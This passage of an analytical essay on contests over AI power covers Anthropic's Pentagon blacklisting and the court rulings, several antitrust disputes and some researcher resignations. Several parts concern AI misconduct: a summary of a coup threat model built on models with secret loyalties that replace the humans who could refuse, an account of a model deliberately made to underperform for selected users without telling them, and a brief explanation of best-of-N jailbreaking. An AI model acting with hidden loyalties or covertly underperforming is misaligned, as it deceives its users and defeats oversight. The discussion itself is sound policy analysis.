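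President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that military contractors could not do any business with the company, as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). In early March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind that label to keep compromised products out of government systems.

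Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each prohibition, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons, which is a safety argument and would lapse if the models improved. It said that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, an objection that grows stronger as models improve. Governments can lawfully gather a great deal of data about their citizens, but they have never had enough staff to read it all. A capable model could read it all, so a promise to stay within the law permits far more surveillance than it did when legislators wrote the law.

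The Pentagon's defenders also make an argument about power. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Unlike the president, Amodei was not chosen by anyone outside Anthropic. The department also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official, Emil Michael, wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood.

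The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic for refusing. Anthropic's refusal left the government free to look elsewhere, whereas Hegseth's order would have cut the company off from a large part of the economy. The Pentagon's position would be stronger if no other company could supply a comparable model, but it had another supplier the same day.

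#### The staff letter and OpenAI's deal

Employees at Google and OpenAI saw that the Pentagon could play the labs off against one another. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The Decoder counted about 225 names early on, and TechRadar later put the total at nearly a thousand. The signatories wrote that dividing the companies works only "if none of us know where the others stand". They hoped that publicity would stop the companies from competing to give up restrictions.

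OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which allowed all lawful uses, on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would enforce its limits by running the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved. In a leaked memo to Anthropic employees, Amodei called this "safety theater". Altman admitted within days that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added wording on the surveillance of Americans.

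OpenAI can fairly say that a lab inside the Pentagon's systems has some influence over how officers use its models, while an excluded lab has none. The value of that influence depends on whether OpenAI would ever withdraw service over a lawful use it disliked, and the way Anthropic was treated suggested that doing so would bring OpenAI serious harm.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal in March. Kalinowski accepted that AI has a role in national security, but objected mainly that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its guardrails. This objection is almost entirely about power, because it concerns how a few people made the decision and would hold even if the final terms were good.

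More than 560 Google employees made a related point in a later letter, when their company was close to a deal of its own. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work because surveillance or lethal uses could happen without their knowledge. Staff can't object to uses they never hear about, and a contractual ban offers little protection if only the customer can see whether it is being followed.

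#### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and by late 2026 two courts had reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under the narrower law. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Lin considered the designation "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had by then submitted its full justification, but Lin wrote that "the record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

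On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that a bad motive isn't necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't be expected to keep using old versions. They also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish the company for its views on AI policy.

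Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat".

Henderson's warning applies to the whole industry, because every frontier lab shapes its models' behaviour through training. On the majority's reading, almost any lab could qualify as a risk if its models declined to do something the military wanted. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed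 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed several pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

A win may come too late for Anthropic to regain its classified work. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified systems.

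The appeals court's ruling makes labs answer to one government official, who can act first and hear objections afterwards. Someone who only wants labs to answer to the government might welcome that, but a law passed by Congress on military and domestic uses of AI would be easier to defend, because it would bind the Pentagon as well as the labs and neither could rewrite it alone.

### How AI could replace the people who can refuse

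Kalinowski's resignation and the letter signed by a thousand engineers could put pressure on their employers because the employers needed their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that advanced AI could end that dependence, first inside the labs and eventually in governments and armies. They think a very small group, or even one person, could then take over an established democracy.

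Their argument concerns AI systems considerably more capable than today's, and its central mechanism works like this:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers. These people can refuse, resign or warn others.
2. AI systems become good enough to do most of those people's jobs.
3. Leaders replace staff with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed. No one has to be planning a coup at this stage.
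4. Whoever controls the systems' training and instructions decides whom they obey. If the answer is "the person at the top", every copy obeys that person, and none of them resigns or talks to a journalist.
5. The person at the top can now give an illegal order without persuading anyone to carry it out.

The hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The plotters had the formal authority to order the attack, but they needed people to carry it out.

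The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or leak. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the rest. A plot that needs ten people then has about a 90% chance of meeting no resistance, while one that needs a thousand has a chance of roughly 1 in 23,000. The 1% figure is invented, and real soldiers' choices depend on what their comrades do, so large plots succeed far more often than this suggests. Still, it is hard to think of a reason why needing fewer willing people would make a coup harder.

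Davidson and his co-authors describe two further dangers that come more directly from the labs. A lab's leaders could build secret loyalties into a model, so that it passes every inspection but serves them at a critical moment, perhaps after the military has installed it in its systems. A few people could also keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy while everyone else works with weaker ones. Recursive self-improvement would worsen this second danger, because a lab whose AI systems did its research might pull far ahead of its rivals and would need fewer human researchers who might object.

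#### How close this is

The second step has partly begun. Goldman relayed a Washington Post report that the US military used a targeting system containing Claude in its operations in Iran, and that planning that once took weeks now happened almost in real time. As a result, presumably fewer people are involved in each decision. But officers still chose the targets, with the system's help.

Replacing whole institutions is much further off. In June 2026 Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5, then its strongest model, did not seem close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Models have improved since then, but a coup also requires physical force. Most police officers and soldiers are still human, and armies usually take years to adopt new equipment.

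A sceptic can add that power is more divided than the argument tends to imply. Several labs have models of similar strength, they watch each other closely, and each would have strong reasons to expose or resist a rival's attempt. The strength of this check depends on how large a lead one group could gain and how quickly. If the leading labs stay a few months apart, a would-be dictator will face opponents with nearly equal tools. But there might be no time to organise a response if AI-run research turned a lead of months into a decisive one. Nobody has good evidence yet on how likely that is, and this question probably accounts for more of the disagreement about AI-enabled coups than differing views of lab executives' character.

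#### Models that refuse

Davidson and his co-authors want labs to train models to refuse to help with coups, much as soldiers have a duty to disobey illegal orders, and to let outsiders inspect the models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could compromise all of those systems.

Anthropic has adopted part of this programme. Its published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, requires Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. This is a serious reply to the charge that labs want obedient machines for their own use, but Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the model on it and could change both. The constitution also covers the company's general-access models and allows specialised ones to differ. Outsiders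 would need to inspect the training to know whether the rule applied to the models that could do the most damage.

The remedy also conflicts with the ruling the Pentagon won in Washington. A model that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and the judges took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On their reasoning, a lab that built the safeguard against coups into a military model might be creating a supply chain risk. The worries about coups and shutdowns are both reasonable, but if soldiers may disobey unlawful orders, it would be odd to forbid the systems that replace them from doing so.

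### Fable 5 and access to the frontier

Coups remain hypothetical, but labs already decide who may use their best models and for what. In June 2026, Anthropic provoked a backlash among AI researchers by making one such decision in a way users couldn't see.

The facts are in the system card, the long technical document that Anthropic published with Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic replaced the relevant passage two days later, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had already copied it. The company said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. It listed three methods:

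- changing the prompt, which is the text the model receives
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters

The user would see none of this. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

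The hidden limit applied to requests about frontier AI development, which Fable 5 answered itself, but less well than it could have. The limit did not cover distillation, which Anthropic's original text listed with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as subjects with visible safeguards. Fable 5 openly passed requests on those subjects to a weaker model.

Anthropic's stated reason was that it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. When it reversed course, it explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison also preserved. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly and let the company ship the model sooner. It now called its choice to hide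 the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

The current system card confirms that flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect directly to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic kept the limit itself, although Willison had hoped it would drop the whole category.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the original policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former Trump White House AI adviser, found it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Fortune (2026) summarised the complaint as a basic expectation that a tool should do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't.

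A researcher who gets weak help with an experiment can't tell whether the idea is poor or the model is holding back. Anthropic's low estimate of the affected traffic, 0.03%, offers little reassurance, because no user could have known whether they were affected. Anthropic announced its policy, which counts strongly in its favour, but the episode is still uncomfortably relevant to secret loyalties because it showed that a lab is willing and able to make a model underperform for selected people without their knowledge.

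#### Konwinski's objection

The episode helped prompt *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks who now funds AI research and startups. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that many lab leaders are thoughtful people facing hard problems. His complaint about Anthropic was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", and he would presumably have objected even if the policy had been wise.

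Konwinski compares AI to railways, electricity and the internet, technologies that changed who could build things and who held power. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so the universities that did much of the founding research can't work on the systems that came from it. Scientists who want to work at the frontier must join one of a few secretive companies or get permission from one. He thinks this makes AI less safe as well as less fair. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he expects the same of AI.

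The labs reply that misuse is a real danger and someone has to set limits. The Fable 5 system card contains some of the best evidence for this. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. The task was beneficial, and six teams are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that the model can substitute for rare expertise that would also help someone build a weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It would be wrong for a company that believed this to release the model without restrictions.

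This justifies the limits on biology far better than the limit that caused the outcry. Anthropic had tested what its model could do for a biologist with bad intentions. Its case against helping other AI developers rested on a general concern about the pace of progress, and many of the people affected by that limit would have been its competitors. A section heading in the same system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's concern may well be sincere, and the safety case gives reasons to share it. But a lab that limits its rivals' research for the public good has a commercial interest in the decision, so outsiders need to be able to see the limit and contest it.

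The misuse argument also leaves open who should set the limits. A public body could decide which biological requests are too dangerous, hear appeals from researchers and apply the same rules to every lab. Lab leaders can answer that no such body exists and that they have to decide now whether to release their models. That is a strong excuse in the short run, but it weakens with each year in which they could have handed some of these decisions to someone else.

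#### A research commons

Konwinski proposes a research commons, an institution where scientists from universities, companies and public bodies would share enough computing power to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. He says he does not want openness at all costs, so his proposal differs from a simple call for open-weight models. At a meeting called Open Frontier, he and other researchers resolved to build the commons.

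He is encouraged by the history of the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. The comparison is encouraging but somewhat strained. A network protocol is a set of rules that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas each new frontier model costs billions. Openly releasing a model could also give someone expert help with a pathogen, which publishing a protocol doesn't do.

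Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest labs, and hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards methods the labs have overlooked. That could produce valuable science, including safety research that no lab has a commercial reason to do. But the largest labs would still control the strongest models, and researchers would still need a company's permission to study them. A cheaper step would be to require labs to give qualified outside researchers access on published terms, with a right of appeal if refused.

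If the commons did reach the frontier, its managers would have to decide who could use its models for virology or hacking, which is the kind of authority that Konwinski objects to in Anthropic. They might use it more legitimately, because they could publish their rules, include outsiders in their decisions and answer to the governments that funded them. Konwinski doesn't say in his essay how they would be chosen or who could remove them.

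## The competition case against the leading labs

Even a startup founder who doesn't care who governs AI can lose a business to OpenAI or Anthropic. Many software companies build their product around a model they rent from one of the two labs. They fear that the labs will become gatekeepers, whose terms they must accept to reach customers.

Critics usually compare the leading labs to Apple and Google. For years Apple took up to 30% of most digital sales in its App Store, decided which apps could appear there and sold competing apps of its own. Google held a similar position on Android phones. Developers complained but stayed, because nearly every smartphone ran Apple's or Google's software.

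The labs would be gatekeepers in this sense only if they had similar market power, which economists define as the ability to keep prices high or terms poor for a long time without losing much business. Even a lab with the best model lacks market power if its customers can leave as soon as someone else has a better one.

### How a lab could become a gatekeeper

The cost of training keeps most would-be rivals out. A developer has to spend billions of dollars before it knows whether its model is good, and a lab with many customers can spread that cost over far more sales than a newcomer can. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, Babu reported for Reuters, and few investors would back an unproven challenger on that scale.

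The labs' contracts also limit what customers may build. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms go further and forbid using Claude to build a competing product or service. The labs have a fair reason for this, because a rival that trains on a model's answers gets much of the benefit of the original training without paying for it. Mark Suman, who runs the startup Maple, finds the restrictions odd coming from companies that trained on the whole internet without paying royalties. The clauses also restrict law-abiding customers the most. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that alarmed US officials in July, was allegedly distilled from Fable 5. An American startup that tried the same thing would risk being sued and losing access to Claude.

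Each new product that Anthropic launches turns another group of customers into competitors, and the contract's ban on competing products, read literally, may then put them in breach. There is no sign that Anthropic has enforced the ban this way against a software partner, but a founder can reasonably dislike depending on the company's restraint.

Labs also control price and access. Tim Leehealey, a co-founder of the startup Strike48, said that the company had standardised on particular Claude models, and that Anthropic then raised their prices and later discontinued them. For a while this cost Strike48 about $30,000 a day. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding startup, with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd"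 to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic's reluctance is understandable, but OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf had to find other ways to serve its users in the meantime.

Experienced researchers are scarce, which makes catching up even harder. In mid-2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to lead a new superintelligence team. Madhyamam Online reported that the team also included recruits from Apple, OpenAI and leading universities. Small companies can't match such offers. But OpenAI lost people in that round of hiring, which weakens the claim that the two leading labs are keeping the talent for themselves. California law also voids most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so even a lab that outbids others for a researcher can't easily stop that person from leaving.

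### Claude Design and Figma

Software companies probably worry most about a supplier that starts to compete with them, as Anthropic did with Figma in April 2026. Figma, which makes software for designing and testing the screens of apps and websites, was a prominent Claude customer. Anthropic had published a case study in which Figma staff praised Claude's speed, accuracy and taste. On 17 February Figma announced a partnership involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that an analyst on Figma's earnings call asked whether working with Anthropic and OpenAI might let the "fox into the hen house". Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, said he was excited to do more with Anthropic.

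On 14 April Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, resigned from Figma's board. According to Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, he had no disagreement with the company. Krieger was co-leading Anthropic's experimental products team, which launched Claude Design three days after he resigned.

Anthropic presented Claude Design as a way to make prototypes, slides and marketing pages by describing them. Users could refine the results through conversation, comments and sliders. The tool could also learn a company's colours and typefaces from its existing files. Users could send finished work to Canva, but devtake, a small technology site, found no way to export it to Figma, another design company. Anthropic described the product as "intended to complement" Figma, but investors were not convinced, and Figma's shares fell about 7%.

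At a private event on 20 April, one of Figma's directors asked Field about Anthropic. Konrad (2026) reports in *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* that Field praised Krieger but said of the company, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." OpenAI's board had used almost the same words about Altman when it dismissed him in 2023, and an audience of AI insiders would have recognised them.

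Other customers treated the episode as a warning. Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the workplace software company Notion, said some companies "might have been overly trusting". Ashish Nagar, chief executive of LevelAI, said the industry was learning that model providers are "competitors, not utilities", and advised companies to make every model replaceable. Some founders switched to cheaper open-weight models. Field had softened a little by June. Asked about betrayal in Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*, he said "It's complicated". He also said that models should always be "swappable", and that Figma used several, including open-weight models and some small ones of its own.

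#### Was it unfair competition?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have kept a better model for itself. A developer recorded Claude Design's network traffic and described the results in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. The product was a long set of written instructions, 55 tools and a second AI agent that checked the work. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which any customer could rent, so Figma could have built something similar.

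Anthropic did have a cost advantage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a design task costs Anthropic $4 to run and that it charges outside customers $10 for the same computing. Figma has to charge more than $10 to make money, while Anthropic can charge $8 and still earn $4. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Anthropic also included Claude Design in its ordinary subscriptions, which makes it harder for a rival to charge separately for similar features. But the squeeze works only while Figma has to buy from Anthropic. If another lab sells an equally good model for $5, Figma can match the $8 price and still earn $3.

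Figma's later results suggest that it had such alternatives. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 43% higher than a year earlier and its in-house model's share of the work had doubled, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026). Its stock had still fallen about 41% since the start of the year. Investors may be right that AI will eventually hurt the company, but losing customers to a better or cheaper product is an ordinary business risk.

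Stratechery's interviewer, Ben Thompson, suggested why Anthropic might enter the market. If customers like Figma can easily swap one model for another, a lab is easy to replace unless it has its own relationship with the people who use the software. On this view, Claude Design is a sign that Anthropic lacked power over its customers and was trying to gain it.

Field's complaint about candour is harder to dismiss. Krieger, a leader of the team behind a rival product, sat on Figma's board until three days before the product launched. No public evidence shows that he passed on confidential information, and he was right to resign, since US antitrust law restricts people from serving as directors or officers of two competing companies. Even so, a company sharing its plans with a partner would want to know much earlier that the partner was building a competing product.

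### The dispute over data retention

Customers also worry about what a supplier can learn from their data once it competes with them. Many businesses had agreed zero data retention with Anthropic, so the company would not store their prompts or Claude's answers. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that it will now keep prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

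The company cited safety, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A filter that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic promised that its staff could not read stored conversations by default, that only a few approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that every such access would leave a permanent record.

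Within a day, Babu relayed a report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new rule, which let Anthropic keep flagged material for up to two years. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes a fear that an investigation might expose customer data or company secrets to a rival. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because they would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that many businesses declined to use the model at all.

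OpenAI saw an opportunity and in August promised approved business customers zero data retention on its most capable models. It also previewed a system for detecting misuse without letting its staff read the content. Anthropic relaxed its position when it released Fable 5.1 at the end of that month. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends any warnings to the customer's own staff. Eligible customers could have zero retention until the system was ready. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, took this as a sign that business customers were beginning to influence how labs design their safeguards.

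The concession was narrower than that headline suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default in November. The temporary exemption covers eligible organisations' "own internal business applications", and a company that sells a product built on Claude must agree terms with Anthropic before extending zero retention to its customers. A large bank can therefore get zero retention more easily than a startup that sells software to banks. Anthropic may have good security reasons for this, but one would also expect this result if customers with more bargaining power got better terms.

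The rule was probably about safety. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ..." and could lose the company business if rivals didn't follow. A lab that wanted data for commercial advantage would be unlikely to choose a rule that drove away valuable customers. But a business that competes with Anthropic has reason to worry about who holds its data, whatever the motive. Storing the data on the customer's side removes much of that worry, but not all of it, because by early September neither lab had explained how its software would scan data that the lab says it can't see.

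### Zuckerberg's case for distributed AI

Mark Zuckerberg has made the most prominent statement of the gatekeeper argument by a rival executive. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that the defining question about superintelligence is "who will have access to it". He contrasted a technology restricted to a few institutions with one that empowers everyone.

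The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejected the idea that AI systems or a small group of experts should decide what is best for society, and called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argued that wide access to powerful AI would improve cybersecurity, much as open-source software had, because more people could find and fix flaws. He accepted that biological risks were different and would require governments and other institutions to coordinate.

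By then Meta had stopped openly releasing its best models and was selling access to them through a paid interface and a subscription, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Zuckerberg had signalled the change a year earlier, when he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). But in another essay in August 2026, he again presented open source as the better path (Fortune, 2026).

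If Meta offers its models only through a paid interface, it can raise the price, withdraw a model or refuse a customer, which are the powers founders fear in Anthropic's hands. Zuckerberg could reply that wide distribution means cheap access for billions of people, which Meta can offer without giving its models away. But a reader persuaded by the op-ed would want strong open-weight models or enforceable rules on access, and Meta's current strategy guarantees neither. This is a good reason to doubt that Meta is the remedy, though Zuckerberg could still be right about the danger of concentration.

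Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute attacked the August essay on safety grounds. He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to help bring about a pause. Having more companies with superintelligence will not reassure someone who thinks nobody can control it.

### A temporary lead or lasting power?

By the usual measure, the market is highly concentrated. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. For these three companies alone, the total is 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and the US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

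The same estimates show how quickly a lead can disappear. Two years earlier, OpenAI had held 50% of that spending and Anthropic 12%. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes the lead passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, while OpenAI missed its own targets for revenue and users. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any model so that they could switch, an option app developers never had with Apple.

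Google was close behind again in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Gemini 4 Neon third in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2, at roughly half the cost per task. Three weeks earlier, another Gemini 4 model had briefly led the same ranking.

Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for less demanding work. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Opus. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. Customers have little reason to pay ten times as much for work Ergo can do, though they may have to for harder problems.

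Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today will cost about $8 a year from now, so no lab can charge a high price for the same capability for long. The evidence is weaker for the newest models, because some customers can't wait a year for the price to fall. Costs could also fall quickly under a monopoly if the technology improved fast enough.

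Anthropic's prices fit both points. It kept the base price of Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). But it cut by 75% the charge for reusing text the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It later released Opus 5.5, which, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*, is about as good as Fable 5.1 for most tasks and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5.

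The labs answer the monopoly charge by pointing to intense rivalry and heavy costs, and both are real. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that as the two companies prepared to sell shares to the public, executives at each pressed bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers to stop leaks. Axios relayed a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if its revenue didn't grow faster.

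A company with heavy costs can still have market power, since it can accept losses now to drive out rivals and raise prices later. That plan works only if the rivals stay out. Google, Amazon and Meta can fund their models from other profitable businesses, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble outlasting them.

The retention dispute is probably the best direct test so far of whether the leading labs are gatekeepers. Anthropic imposed a term that customers disliked, some of them refused the product, a competitor advertised something better, and Anthropic gave way to its largest customers in less than three months. Apple, by contrast, kept its 30% commission for more than a decade. On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic lead a concentrated market but still face competition, and they are not yet gatekeepers.

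The AI market looks competitive today, but that could change in several ways. Companies can swap models fairly easily now, but it will be harder to replace an AI agent that has spent two years learning a firm's files, habits and accounts. Google and Amazon also own large stakes in Anthropic, so two of its strongest competitors profit when it does well. Chinese open-weight models could fall behind if the US tightens its limits on advanced chips. Recursive self-improvement could make one lab's short lead permanent, and critics who expect that soon have good reason to worry about concentration now.

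### Antitrust inquiries and lawsuits

Competition authorities first worried that older technology companies would take over the labs. The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff warned in January 2025 that such deals could make it harder for labs to change cloud provider and could limit other developers' access to computing power and talent. The UK's competition authority examined the same three partnerships and had decided by March 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation.

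Elon Musk's companies X and xAI made a claim closer to the gatekeeper argument when they sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025. They alleged that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out rival chatbots such as xAI's Grok. The judge allowed the case to proceed that autumn without ruling on its merits. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base its next generation of AI features on Google's Gemini, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI has shut rivals out of the iPhone.

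Founders with complaints like Figma's would struggle to win a case under US law. The law allows a company to win a large market share with a better product, enter its customers' markets and, in most circumstances, choose whom it supplies. A plaintiff alleging illegal monopolisation has to prove both market power and conduct that shuts out competitors by improper means. The ease of switching that protects Figma today would also make market power hard to prove.

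## Personal, mixed and self-interested motives

A startup founder who complains about a supplier has an obvious commercial motive, but many insiders' motives are harder to classify. Some object to things that have little to do with extinction, concentrated power or market share. Others have several motives at once, or profit if people believe them, so readers have to decide how much to discount their claims.

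### Advertising, values and copyright

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, in the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there as a researcher, helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which also ran in DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig worried that advertisers could use what people had already told ChatGPT to manipulate them. Users had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior purpose. She didn't think advertising was immoral, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

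OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT said. Hitzig expected the first version to follow these rules. She doubted that later versions would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and gradually abandoned both promises.

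Hitzig's complaint is partly about harm, but the harm would come from a product working as its owner intended. It is also partly about power, because she wanted independent people to have binding authority over how OpenAI uses conversations. More competition might even make the problem worse, because several companies selling advertisements would compete for the same users' attention.

Hitzig suggested three remedies. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge that funds cheap access for everyone else, much as US telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service. A board that included users' representatives could control the use of personal data. Or users could place their data in a cooperative, as members of the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA do. The surcharge would probably need a law behind it, since any lab that charged it alone would lose business to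 the others. Outsiders can check her forecast about OpenAI's rules by comparing later advertisements with the original promises.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left the same week. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users. In his published letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He praised his colleagues' kindness and sincerity, and planned to explore a degree in poetry.

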